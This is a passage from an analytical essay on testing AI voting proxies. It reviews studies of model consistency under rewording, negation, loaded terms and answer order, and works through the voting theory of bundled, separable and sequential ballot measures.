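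Cho and colleagues reran each of the 99,099 failing tests nine times. Of these tests, 62% failed in most of the ten runs and 28% failed in every run. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern. That conclusion seems too lenient for voting, since the other 38% failed in no more than half of the runs.

The repeats also show that a persistent flip isn't necessarily a real error. Among the failures the researchers reviewed, 46% of those caused by a badly altered input recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real errors. If the alteration changes the question, the model can consistently give a different answer from the one it gave to the original.

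False alarms matter more as proxies improve, because they make up a larger share of all alarms. Suppose 5% of variants change the meaning and the proxy changes its vote on a fifth of these, so 1% of all variants cause false alarms. If a weak proxy also changes its vote on 10% of the variants that preserve the meaning, about one alarm in ten is false. If a better proxy does so on only 1% of them, about half are false.

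Automatic checks can remove many bad variants before they reach the proxy. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) describes one that uses a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. It accepts a variant only if the variant and the original each follow from the other. Checking only that the variant follows from the original would miss omissions. "The city will charge drivers and fund buses" implies "the city will charge drivers", so a variant without the buses would pass. The reverse check rejects it because the charge alone doesn't imply any money for buses. The two-way check should also reject the official label of Proposition 58 as a variant of the description that disclosed the repeal.

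Faghih and colleagues had language models judge whether two wordings were equivalent, and human annotators agreed with the result on 97–98% of 1,072 pairs. But even if only 2% of accepted variants were not equivalent to the original, about 18% of ballots with ten variants would have at least one. The pairs were also short questions, and judging whether two long legal texts are equivalent is much harder.

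### Variants from the laws of logic

In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) generate variants in a way that makes such mistakes less likely. Each test problem has some premises and a conclusion, and the model must say whether the premises make the conclusion true, false or unknown. Each problem is written in both English and first-order logic, a formal notation for statements with words like "all", "some", "not" and "or". A program rewrites a formula using a law of logic that never changes whether the formula is true. A language model then translates the new formula into English.

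The law of contraposition turns "All birds can fly" into "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". Some laws of logical equivalence would produce natural variants of a ballot. For example, "Vendors may not sell fireworks or alcohol in parks" is equivalent to "Vendors may not sell fireworks in parks, and they may not sell alcohol in parks".

Zhou and colleagues used 20 relations in four groups. They applied these to three existing collections of logic problems, producing 76,298 pairs, each with an original problem and a variant. They then ran a sample of 3,091 pairs on six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

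| What changes | Number of relations | Example | Pairs with different answers, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The form of a statement | 10 | Contraposition | 24.81% |
| Names of things or properties | 2 | "Social media application" becomes "property P" | 33.06% |
| The set of premises | 5 | A different order, or a repeated premise | 16.33% |
| The conclusion | 3 | A double negation | 33.78% |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave different answers least often overall (20.84%), and DeepSeek Reasoner most often (29.44%). Logic determines the correct answer to each problem, so a model that gives two different answers to the same problem must have got at least one wrong.

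Sampling noise explains only part of this. Zhou and colleagues set the temperature to zero for four of the models, but couldn't for the other two, o4-mini and DeepSeek Reasoner. Faghih and colleagues found that even at temperature zero, repeated runs of the same wording disagreed in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases. Their models and questions were different, but noise of that size would still be far below 20%.

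The rates are weak evidence of how often a proxy would flip on real ballots. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and many of the variants look nothing like a ballot. One relation adds a falsehood to the conclusion, as in "or five times five equals one". Replacing every meaningful word with a letter also removes clues that help a model keep track of the problem. Reordering the premises is closer to what a ballot author might do, and the group that contains it had the lowest rate.

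To find out how many of the reported failures were false, Zhou and colleagues sampled 360 of the 4,613 pairs with different answers. GPT-5.4 screened them for changes of meaning and flagged 54, which people then checked. They found 5 false reports, about 1.4% of the sample. Four were mistranslations, and in the fifth the software had misread the model's answer. The true rate could be higher, since nobody checked the 306 pairs that GPT-5.4 had passed, but it would have to be far higher to approach the 38% in the review by Cho and colleagues.

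Zhou, Fang and Zheng (2026) describe further safeguards in a companion paper on the software. A theorem prover checks that any rule a user adds preserves equivalence, and the translator rewrites only the sentences that the rule has changed. But the prover works on formulas, so it cannot catch a bad translation into English. The logic problems also came with formulas, whereas somebody would first have to translate a ballot measure into logic, and a mistake there could affect every variant.

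### What passing the test cannot show

A proxy that always votes yes passes every paraphrase test but fails when the ballot is negated, because its vote should then reverse. But a proxy that mistakes its principal for her political opposite could pass both tests and still vote wrong every time.

The LGMT results show that consistency can be weak evidence of accuracy. GPT-5.2 answered 73.3% of the original problems correctly. It gave the same answer to the original and the variant in 73.2% of pairs, but that shared answer was wrong in 16.4% of all pairs, so it was right in about 78% of the consistent pairs. A consistent answer was therefore only four or five percentage points more likely to be correct than the model's answers overall. For the other five models, the difference was between about three and eight points. Passing with ten variants would presumably be stronger evidence than passing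 with one, but Zhou and colleagues tested only pairs.

A failure is also only weak evidence that the original answer was wrong. When GPT-5.2 gave two different answers, its answer to the original problem was still correct 62% of the time.

Choosing a proxy only for its consistency could favour a worse one. Zhou and colleagues tested DeepSeek Reasoner with and without a prompt to reason step by step. Without the prompt, it gave different answers in 20.7% of pairs and got 61.8% of the original problems right. With the prompt, it gave different answers in 29.4% of pairs but got 72.4% of the original problems right.

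Testers can catch some consistent but useless proxies by making changes that *should* matter. Rauba and colleagues tested medical advice this way, altering both details that shouldn't affect a recommendation, such as the patient's name, and details that should, such as a cholesterol level that moves the patient into a different risk group. For a proxy, a tester could raise the driving charge from $5 to $500, or replace the evidence about the principal with evidence about someone who holds opposite views. If the vote never changes, the proxy is probably ignoring the ballot or the principal. Measuring how often the proxy votes as the principal would still requires votes she has cast or her own answers to the same ballots.

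## What tests of rewording and option order have found

Voting-advice websites ask people whether they agree with a few dozen policy statements and then show them which parties gave similar answers. The statements read much like ballot questions, so they are good for testing a proxy. *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) tested six language models on 239 of these statements, taken from elections in seven European countries. The study asked for the models' own opinions, so its results show how steady a model's answers are but not how well it would represent anyone.

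### Paraphrases and negations

Each statement came with three paraphrases, a negation that added a word such as "not", and an opposite that changed a verb or an adjective. A consistent model would give the same answer to the paraphrases and reverse it for the negation and the opposite. Ceron and colleagues ran every prompt 30 times and counted an answer as settled only if the runs leaned clearly one way. Llama-2 70B, the largest of the six models, gave settled answers on more than 80% of the statements, while two of the smaller models did so on only about 40%.

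Six students also answered 50 of the statements, along with one paraphrase, the negation and the opposite of each. The table shows how far answers to each version agreed with answers to the original.

| | Paraphrase | Negation | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 |

These figures are values of Cohen's kappa:

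κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two sets of answers would match if they were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means the answers always match, 0 means they match as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means they match less often than that. Negating a question should reverse the answer, so a lower kappa is better in that test.

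If yes and no are equally common, chance agreement is 50%. On that assumption, the figures mean that Llama-2 70B gave the same answer to a statement and its paraphrase about 95% of the time, as did the students. It reversed its answer to the negation about 68% of the time, compared with about 85% for the students.

The 68% is a rough figure because kappa also depends on how often a model says yes. Suppose a model agrees with 80% of the original statements and 20% of the negations. A kappa of −0.36 then means it reversed its answer 92% of the time. If it agrees with 70% of both, the same kappa means it reversed its answer only 57% of the time. Ceron and colleagues report that nearly all the models agreed more often than they disagreed, at least where their answers were stable, so the comparison with the students is less exact than it looks. Still, the small models Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B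 did no better than random answers on the negation and opposite tests.

The students weren't perfectly consistent either. Some of their apparent mistakes on the opposites may not be mistakes, since a person who likes the fuel tax as it is can reject both "raise the fuel tax" and "lower the fuel tax". It is harder to defend rejecting both "the state should raise the fuel tax" and "the state should not raise the fuel tax". People probably get confused when they disagree with a statement containing "not", and a proxy that copied their answers would copy these mistakes too.

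Negation matters because some ballots ask whether to repeal a law and others ask whether to keep it. A proxy that handles paraphrases well but negation poorly could have an accurate model of what its principal wants and still vote the wrong way.

### Contested terms

Ballot authors often choose words for their associations, so their wording can differ from a neutral paraphrase. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such words on ten models, some of them recent, using pairs of questions on ten political topics from the United States, Britain and Australia. The questions in each pair differed only in terms that opposing camps prefer, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The models again gave their own opinions, either on a five-point scale or in free text that other models scored on the same scale.

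In both formats, every model moved towards the camp that prefers the term used. The average difference between the two wordings was 0.74 points. Often the shift only made an opinion stronger or weaker, which would not change a yes-or-no vote, but in some pairs the model switched sides. The seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, switched sides in 24.0% of pairs in multiple choice and 9.8% in free text (16.9% overall). The three closed models did so in 7.3% and 1.2% (4.2% overall).

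The average for the closed models combines very different rates. GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. A developer could therefore avoid much of the problem, at least for multiple-choice answers, by choosing a model that rarely switches. None of the three was its maker's strongest model, so stronger ones may switch even less often.

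Sampling noise probably accounts for some of the switches. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked each question five times, and in multiple choice Qwen 3.6 27B contradicted itself between runs in 10.9% of cases, compared with 8.7% or less for every other model. But noise can't explain why all ten models moved in the predicted direction. The free-text figure is also less certain because, for the open-weight models, it ranges from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which model does the scoring.

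The effect also varied by topic, averaging 1.10 points for the war in Gaza and 1.01 for gun control but only 0.28 for immigration, even though immigration vocabulary is a well-known example of loaded language. One possible reason is that models have seen so many arguments about those words that they now infer little from them. A test that covered only immigration would have underestimated the problem.

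Macmillan-Scott and colleagues concede that the paired terms are not strictly equivalent, because a label can carry its own assumptions. Two ballots that differed only in these terms could easily have the same legal effect but convey different information. The extra information is mostly about whoever chose the words. In a chat, a user who writes "illegal immigrants" gives some evidence of their own politics, and a model that tends to agree with its users may lean the same way. On a ballot, the phrase comes from the ballot's author, so it is no evidence of what the principal thinks. If a proxy reacts to it as a chatbot would, the author's politics will influence the principal's vote.

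### Added premises

The same researchers also tested questions that include a claim favouring one side. One version of a question about immigration might mention pressure on public services, for example, and another might mention economic growth. The average difference was 1.14 points, clearly more than for contested terms.

These shifts should not be combined with those from contested terms into a single measure of sensitivity to wording, because a premise adds content. In the multiple-choice version, the models had to indicate how far they agreed with two different statements. A model could agree both that immigration strains public services and that it helps the economy without contradicting itself, and the scoring would still record a shift. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues therefore describe this result as a difference in agreement rather than a pure change of policy stance.

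The result still matters for ballots that open with a preamble. A proxy that accepts every "whereas" clause as true has the weakness that Hall exploited with his Disney proposal. The remedy is to check the claims. An invariance test can't show whether those claims should have influenced the proxy's vote.

Contested terms also had a larger effect in multiple choice than in free text for nine of the ten models, while premises had a larger effect in free text for eight of them. A proxy that writes out its reasons before voting might therefore be less sensitive to loaded nouns and more sensitive to one-sided preambles. This is only a guess, because the models did rather different tasks in the two formats.

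### Rewording the instructions

A proxy's prompt contains instructions as well as the ballot, and small changes to the instructions can matter too. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared 43 models with American voters, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices. They told each model to pretend to be a voter, a member of Congress or a justice, then to answer survey questions, vote on bills or decide cases. As a check, they repeated the survey with other prompts, three of which appear to change only the verb in the instruction, for example from "pretend" to "imagine".

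Agreement with the original answers averaged a Cohen's kappa of 0.765, which would mean that about 12% of answers changed if support and opposition were equally common. Newer models were not noticeably steadier. GPT-4o scored 0.96, compared with 0.80 for GPT-5.4 and 0.76 for Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Some of the changes were presumably noise, but median agreement was above 0.95 when the researchers repeated identical prompts, a check they ran mostly on older models.

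Two further prompts changed the role. Agreement fell to 0.72 when the prompt mentioned no role and to 0.62 when it asked the model to answer as a language model. These drops are not failures of invariance, because asking what a voter would say is a different question from asking for the model's own answer.

Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that their findings are broadly robust to the wording of the prompt. That is reasonable for their purpose, which was to place each model on a political scale, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out when averaged over dozens of questions. But each of a proxy's votes counts separately, so an error on a school bond doesn't make up for one on a driving charge.

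Ceron and colleagues found something similar with six instructions that differed more widely, such as "Do you agree or disagree?" and a request to classify the statement. GPT-3.5 gave the same answer under all six for 83% of the statements, Llama-2 70B for 75%, and Llama-2 7B for only 36%.

A ballot author normally cannot change the instructions, and the developer can keep them fixed so that they never cause two versions of a ballot to get different votes. Fixing the instructions does not stop their wording from affecting votes, however. If "imagine" and "pretend" lead to different votes on one ballot in eight, the developer's choice of verb has decided those votes, and a test that varies only the ballot will not reveal it.

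### Getting every version right

Some tests use factual questions with known correct answers. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on short cases from law, finance and medicine, with many wordings of the question about each case. In one case, a person wants to know whom to name in a small claim against a national chain whose local shop has closed. The correct category is "courts". The wordings include "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?" Others name a wrong category, such as "consumer", or first mention a fact from the case that seems to point to one category.

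The models answered 52% to 61% of the individual yes-or-no questions correctly, but no model answered every version of a case correctly. On multiple-choice questions, average accuracy was similar, at 48% to 60%, but the models got every version right in 1.4% to 35.2% of cases.

The zero sounds worse than it is, because each yes-or-no case had about 63 versions on average. If a model answers each version correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets all *n* versions right with probability *p*ⁿ. This falls quickly as *n* grows:

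| Accuracy on each version | All of 4 right | All of 16 right | All of 63 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13% | 0.03% | Practically 0% |
| 97% | 89% | 61% | 15% |
| 99% | 96% | 85% | 53% |

Two strict scores are comparable only if they use the same number of versions. A developer could make a proxy look better just by testing fewer versions.

Kim and colleagues allow for this by multiplying each model's accuracy rates on the different versions, which gives the strict score it would get if its errors were independent, and comparing the result with its actual score. On multiple-choice versions that suggested a wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B would have got every version right in 1.5% of cases, but it did so in 51.5%. Its errors were therefore concentrated in certain cases, and it answered many others correctly on every version. If proxies behave the same way, rewording would change their votes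 on some ballots and hardly ever on others, so it would be worth identifying the ballots that are sensitive to it.

A simpler explanation for the yes-or-no results is that most of the models leaned towards yes. Each question appeared in a plain and a negated form with opposite correct answers, so a program that always answered yes would score 50%, and the models did only slightly better than that. Mistral 7B got every version with the correct answer "yes" right in 31% of cases, but it never got every version with the correct answer "no" right. The form of the questions may also have contributed, because "No" in reply to "This is not a courts question, correct?" could mean "No, that's wrong" or "No, it isn't". A proxy with the same lean would favour whichever side had got the ballot worded so that "yes" was a vote for its position.

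Naming an option also affected the multiple-choice answers. The models got 55% to 62% right when the question was neutral, 70% to 90% when it named the correct option, and 48% to 62% when it named a wrong one. Ballot questions usually name one plan and require a yes or a no, so they resemble the versions that name an option more than a neutral question such as "What should the city do about traffic?"

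Mentioning a fact that pointed to a wrong option did much less harm than naming the option. Mistral 7B got 28% right when the question named a wrong option without any such fact, and 85% when it only mentioned the fact. Premises had a large effect in the political study, but they added new claims, whereas these facts came from the case the model was given anyway.

These models are poor stand-ins for a good proxy because the largest had only 70 billion parameters and all of them had to answer in a few words without reasoning first. Kim and colleagues left testing closed models and reasoning to later work.

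*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 much stronger models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, their scores averaged 86% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

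Much of that drop would occur even if the variants made no difference. As the table shows, a model that is right 97% of the time gets all four answers right only 89% of the time. The score also combines repeated tries with changes to the question, so it doesn't separate sampling noise from the effect of the variants. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the variants can change the objects or the layout as well as the wording. Some variants are therefore different questions of a similar kind, and could actually be harder.

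Two other features make the 86% pessimistic for reading ballots. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong in a trial, and 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception, which hardly matters for a text ballot.

In another respect the exam is too easy, because each question has one correct answer that most people can see at once. A proxy predicting a close vote has no such answer. The best models can probably interpret a ballot correctly in almost any wording, but neither of these factual tests measures whether they also predict the same vote when the wording changes.

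### The order of answers

A model may favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Ceron and colleagues tested this by swapping the two labels, so that "favorable or detrimental" became "detrimental or favorable". Most models were fairly robust to the swap. Llama-2 7B was the exception, and how badly it did depended on the instruction given with the labels.

Aldahoul and colleagues ran a similar check on bills from the U.S. Congress, which is closer to actual voting. They shuffled the three possible answers, "Yay", "Nay" and "Abstain", and also repeated the prompt with the order unchanged, which separates the effect of order from noise. Across the 31 models tested, all fairly old by now, the median agreement was 0.97 when the order stayed the same and 0.81 when it changed. These figures are Fleiss's kappa, which extends the idea of Cohen's kappa to more than two sets of answers.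 If yes and no were equally common and abstentions rare, two runs would disagree about 1.5% of the time with the same order and about 10% with different orders.

| Model | Same order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Grok 3 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek 2 Lite | 0.98 | 0.23 |

Both models in the last two rows look almost perfectly stable when the same prompt is repeated, but their choices change when the answer options are reordered. Repeating a prompt is therefore no substitute for changing it. The developer usually decides how to list the answers on a yes-or-no ballot, so a ballot author would find this weakness hard to exploit, but it could still bias every vote the proxy casts in the same direction.

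### The order of policies and projects

Whoever writes a ballot can set the order in which policies appear. In the study of Brazilian volunteers, Gudiño-Rosero measured the effect of swapping two policies. The thesis defines the consistency rate as the share of pairs for which a model predicts the same choice whichever policy comes first.

GPT-3.5 Turbo and Falcon 7B generally predicted the same choice in both orders for more than 70% of pairs. The other models did not reach that level, even though some were just as accurate. For the remaining pairs, the predicted choice depended on which policy came first. The models made these predictions at temperature zero, which leaves little room for noise. They had also seen every training pair in both orders, but this did not remove the order effect.

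Some arithmetic shows how much such a swap could tell a developer. If a model's prediction changes with the order, it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so its accuracy on those pairs is exactly 50%. Suppose a model is right 77% of the time, counting both orders, and gives the same prediction in 70% of pairs. If *a* is its accuracy on the consistent pairs, then

0.7*a* + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.77

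and *a* is about 89%. The overall figure of 77% would then be an average of many fairly reliable predictions and some that are no better than a coin toss. A single swap would separate the two groups, and the proxy could treat the second group as cases where it doesn't know what its principal wants.

Two policies can appear in only two orders, so one swap tests them completely. But some cities let residents choose among many projects for a share of the budget. Five projects have 120 possible orders, and ten have more than 3.6 million. A tester can use ten rotations of a ten-project list to put each project in every position once. This would reveal an advantage for the top of the list, but it would miss effects of neighbouring projects, since rotation leaves nearly all the neighbours the same. For example, a modest project might look cheap because it follows an expensive one. Random orders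 would test for both effects but require more runs.

The results for pairs can't simply be scaled up to a long list. A model that reads ten projects might favour the first few, the last few or neither, and a swap of two policies cannot distinguish these patterns. (The sequence in which a council holds separate votes is a different matter, because the result of an earlier vote can change what a later one would do.)

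### From a model's opinions to a principal's

Of these results, only the swapped pairs concern predictions about particular people. Ceron and colleagues and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked models for their own opinions. Wang and Zhang did the same in their imaginary vote. Aldahoul and colleagues had models play a generic voter or politician. The two factual tests involved no opinions. The direct evidence about represented people therefore comes from 2023 and 2024 models that were given only a few background details about each volunteer.

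A proxy could be more or less sensitive to wording than a model speaking for itself. A model may give firm answers about abortion when speaking for itself but have little information about a given principal's view, in which case the wording could affect its vote more. But a principal's record of voting against six new taxes in a row gives the proxy a strong reason to vote against a seventh, whatever the ballot calls it. Hall's imitation of ISS was harder to sway once it had ISS's principles, which is slight evidence that proxies could be less sensitive.

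Macmillan-Scott and colleagues come close to testing this. In a separate part of their experiment, they gave nine of the models short biographies of the user before asking neutral survey questions. Among the eight models that gave enough usable answers to analyse, the user's race, gender, age and education made little difference. Stated ideology made a large difference, with the gap between answers to liberal and conservative users ranging from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. A proxy should respond to its principal's ideology, though the same behaviour looks like flattery in a chatbot.

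Worryingly, the average effect of contested terms was 0.74 points, so changing a few words in the question moved the answer about as far as changing the user's politics did in some models. The comparison probably makes proxies look worse than they would be, because nobody had told the models to answer on the user's behalf. A proxy would have that instruction and, with luck, much more evidence about the user than a one-line biography.

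A test that only counts flips would miss a problem with the ninth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Even after retries, it gave a usable answer to only 59% of the prompts with biographies, and it failed more often for conservative users than for liberal ones. It was among the steadiest models when the terms changed, but a proxy built on it might leave many conservative principals without a vote.

The experiment never combined the biographies with the contested terms, so it can't show whether knowing the user makes a model less sensitive to those terms. A follow-up could test this by building proxies from people's recorded votes, giving each proxy the same ballots in both vocabularies, and varying how many past votes it sees. If knowing the user protects against loaded wording, proxies that see more past votes should flip less often.

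## Bundles, separate votes and the order of voting

Splitting the city's measure on driving charges and buses into two questions changes the choice voters face, whereas paraphrasing it does not. A proxy that votes yes on the combined measure and no on each part may therefore be representing its principal accurately, even though its votes look inconsistent.

### Yes to the package, no to each part

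Suppose the principal values the four possible results as follows, where a higher number is better.

| | Buses pass | Buses fail |
|---|---|---|
| Charge passes | 3 | −2 |
| Charge fails | −1 | 0 |

She likes the whole plan because the charge would pay for the buses and clear the road for them. The charge alone would cost her money whenever she drives and improve nothing. The buses alone would need money from another tax.

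The same four numbers determine her vote on the combined measure and on each part alone. On the combined measure, she compares 3 with 0 and votes yes. If the city proposed only the charge, she would compare −2 with 0 and vote no. If it proposed only the buses, she would compare −1 with 0 and vote no.

When both questions are on the ballot on the same day, her best vote on the charge depends on the chance that the bus spending passes. Call that chance *q*. If the charge passes, the expected value of the result is

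3*q* − 2(1 − *q*) = 5*q* − 2

and if the charge fails, it is

−1 × *q* + 0 × (1 − *q*) = −*q*

She should support the charge if 5*q* − 2 is greater than −*q*, which means *q* must exceed 1/3. By the same calculation, she should support the buses if the charge has more than a 1/6 chance of passing.

A proxy that gives the bus spending a 30% chance should therefore vote no on the charge, and one that gives it a 40% chance should vote yes, although the principal wants the same things in both cases. (Strictly, *q* is the chance that the buses pass given that the vote on the charge is close enough for hers to decide it. Many people will like or dislike both halves, so a close vote on one is evidence about the other.)

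If one model votes for thousands of people, its forecast can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose every resident had this principal's values. Both measures would pass if all the proxies expected them to pass. If the proxies all expected both to fail, both would fail, even though everyone would prefer that both passed. A sentence in the ballot pamphlet predicting that the bus measure will fail might therefore cause both to fail.

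### Separable preferences

A voter's preferences are separable when what she wants on one proposal does not depend on whether another passes. The textbook chapter *Trouble in Direct Democracy* extends this to groups of proposals. A group is separable if the voter ranks the possible results within it the same way whatever happens outside it, and her preferences are completely separable if every group is separable. A proxy that votes yes or no on single proposals only needs each individual proposal to be separable.

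*It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (2023) gives the example of someone who wants ham on a pizza only if it also has pineapple. According to the paper, she has no principled way to vote on ham before she knows whether the pizza will have pineapple. The driving charge example suggests that she does, but she would need a forecast about the pineapple and some idea of how strongly she feels, because a ranking alone is not enough.

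Money is a common reason for preferences to be nonseparable. Golenbiewski, Hodge and Moats (2011), in *Cost-conscious voters in referendum elections*, model voters who care about the total cost and show that this concern can link otherwise unrelated proposals. In 2012 Californians voted on two rival propositions that would each raise taxes for education, and a voter could sensibly want either one but not both.

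*It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* reports that voters' preferences are separable more often than not, even on related issues such as abortion access and aid to families with children. Separable preferences would be rare if voters ranked results at random, since only 8 of the 24 possible rankings are separable for two proposals, and only 96 of 40,320 for three. A proxy can reasonably start by assuming separability and then look for exceptions, especially where one part funds another or several parts draw on the same budget.

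Separability also limits which combinations of votes make sense. If a voter with separable preferences would reject every part of a package, she must also reject the package, because removing each part in turn improves the result. Likewise, if she would accept every part, she must accept the package. If she likes some parts and dislikes others, she could vote either way on the package. So when a proxy votes yes on a package and no on every part, either the parts interact for that principal or the proxy has made a mistake.

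### Results that nobody voted for

Separate votes can produce a combination of results that no voter chose. Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) show in *The paradox of multiple elections* that the winning combination can be the one with the fewest supporters. This can happen with three voters and three proposals.

| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 | Proposal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
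| Voter 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Voter 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 |

All three proposals pass, although nobody voted for all three.

In an earlier version of the paper, Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker looked for the paradox in about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County, where voters faced 28 state propositions in November 1990. No voter was on the winning side of all 28, which is unsurprising because 28 yes-or-no questions have about 268 million possible combinations of answers. The results on three environmental bond issues are more informative. The county's voters approved the first and third and rejected the second, a combination that fewer than 6% of them had chosen. About 26% had voted yes on all three, and 25% had voted no on all three.

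These figures don't show that anyone was unhappy with the result. The three voters in the table might all consider it second best, or they might all think it a disaster. Dean Lacy and Emerson Niou's *A problem with referendums* (2000) shows that when some preferences are nonseparable, the result can lose a majority vote against each alternative, and can even be every voter's last choice.

*Trouble in Direct Democracy* describes three flatmates voting on whether to buy a grill, a foosball table and faster internet. Each likes all three but thinks they can afford only two, so each votes for a different pair. All three purchases pass, which is the result every flatmate ranks last.

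Accurate proxies would not prevent this if each one voted for its principal's favourite combination. Lacy and Niou find that voting on one proposal at a time, or letting voters trade votes, rules out results that everyone ranks last. They also consider set-wise voting, in which people vote on whole combinations. Ranking eight combinations is tedious for a person, but a proxy that has already inferred the ranking could submit it with almost no extra effort. Proxies might therefore make set-wise ballots practical for organisations that would find them too burdensome today.

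### A valid unbundling test

A test that expects the same vote on a package and on each of its parts would penalise the city principal's proxy for being right. A valid test checks each vote against her ranking of the complete results:

1. List every combination of parts passing and failing.
2. Ask the principal to rank the combinations, or have the proxy infer her ranking.
3. Work out from the ranking how she should vote on each form of the ballot.
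4. Run the proxy several times on each form and count the votes that depart from the ranking.

The city principal ranks both parts first, neither second, the buses alone third and the charge alone last. The table shows how she should vote.

| What is on the ballot | What she compares | Correct vote |
|---|---|---|
| Charge and buses as one measure | Both with neither | Yes |
| Charge, with no bus measure planned | Charge alone with neither | No |
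| Buses, with no charge planned | Buses alone with neither | No |
| Charge, after the buses have passed | Both with buses alone | Yes |
| Buses, after the charge has passed | Both with charge alone | Yes |
| Charge, with a vote on the buses the same day | Depends on the forecast | Yes if the buses' chance exceeds 1/3 |
| Buses, with a vote on the charge the same day | Depends on the forecast | Yes if the charge's chance exceeds 1/6 |

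Her ranking determines the first five rows but not the last two. If she valued the whole plan at 10 instead of 3, her ranking would be the same, but the threshold for supporting the charge would fall from 1/3 to 2/13, or about 15%. A tester who has only a ranking can leave out the last two rows, or tell the proxy that the other measure is certain to pass or certain to fail.

If the principal supplies the ranking, a departure from it means that the proxy has predicted her vote wrongly. If the proxy infers the ranking, the test shows only whether the votes fit the proxy's own estimate of her preferences, which could be wrong. The inferred ranking could also change with the wording, so the tester should infer it from several wordings and check whether the results agree.

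The tester must also check that passing both parts separately has the same legal effect as passing the package. If the combined measure reserves the drivers' money for buses but the separate measures don't, passing both separately is a fifth possible result. The principal might value it much less than 3, and it needs its own place in the ranking.

### Finding the parts that interact

A measure with *n* parts has 2ⁿ combinations, so two parts give 4, five give 32 and ten give 1,024. Ranking 32 combinations by comparing two at a time can take 118 comparisons or more, which few principals would answer, and ranking 1,024 can take more than 8,700.

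The tester needs only the comparisons that the ballots involve. A ten-part measure that will pass or fail as a whole requires just one comparison, between passing all ten parts and passing none. The full ranking matters when voters may decide on the parts separately.

A quick check for separability is to compare a voter's best and worst results. As *Trouble in Direct Democracy* explains, the worst result in a separable ranking must be the exact opposite of the best. The city principal's best result is that both parts pass, so if her preferences were separable, her worst would be that neither passes. Her worst is actually that the charge passes alone, so her preferences are nonseparable. This check is conclusive for two parts, but with three or more, a nonseparable ranking can pass it.

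To find out which parts interact, the tester can estimate for each pair

*I* = *v*(both) − *v*(first only) − *v*(second only) + *v*(neither)

where *v* is the value to the principal. If *I* is zero, the value of adding one part is the same whether or not the other passes. For the charge and the buses, *I* is 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6, which is large enough to reverse her vote on either part. Ten parts have 45 pairs to check. If the parts turn out to form five pairs that don't affect one another, the tester needs values for only 5 × 4 = 20 combinations instead of 1,024.

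Checking pairs can miss an interaction among three parts. The flatmates can afford any two of the purchases but not all three, so each pair looks independent unless the third has already passed. The tester should therefore repeat some of the checks on the assumption that other parts have passed. If a limited budget is the only link between the parts, the tester needs fewer answers if it asks how much the principal values each part and how much she would spend in total. For ten parts with known costs, that takes eleven answers.

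If two groups of parts are each separable, then the parts they have in common also form a separable group, and no further questions are needed to establish this. *Trouble in Direct Democracy* uses desserts to show that the two groups combined may not be separable. Someone may always prefer having chocolate syrup to not having it, and always prefer having milk to not having it, whatever else is in the bowl. But if she can have only one, she wants the syrup when there is ice cream and the milk when there isn't.

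### Voting on one proposal at a time

A person can rightly vote differently when votes are held one after another, because she may know the earlier results when she casts her later votes. In another example from *Trouble in Direct Democracy*, three students respond to a parking shortage by voting on whether to double the price of permits and whether to build a garage.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
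|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | Price rise only | Garage only | Both | Neither |
| Mike | Garage only | Both | Price rise only | Neither |
| Pete | Neither | Garage only | Price rise only | Both |

If they vote on both proposals at once and each votes for his favourite result, both proposals fail 2–1, which is the worst result for Dave and Mike. If they vote on the price first and learn that it has failed, Dave will support the garage, which then passes 2–1. His vote on the garage changes from no to yes although his ranking hasn't changed. A proxy that kept voting no to stay consistent would give him his worst result.

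A later vote can also affect an earlier one. Suppose the city votes on the buses first, and everyone knows it will drop the charge if the buses fail. A defeat for the buses is then worth 0 to the principal. If the buses pass, the charge passes later with probability *r*, so the expected value is 3*r* − (1 − *r*), or 4*r* − 1. She should support the buses only if *r* is above 1/4, whereas the threshold was 1/6 when both votes took place on the same day. If *r* is 20%, she should vote yes on the buses in a same-day vote and no when they come first. The same-day threshold is lower because a yes on the buses also helps protect her from ending up with the charge alone, which can't happen if the city drops the charge when the buses fail.

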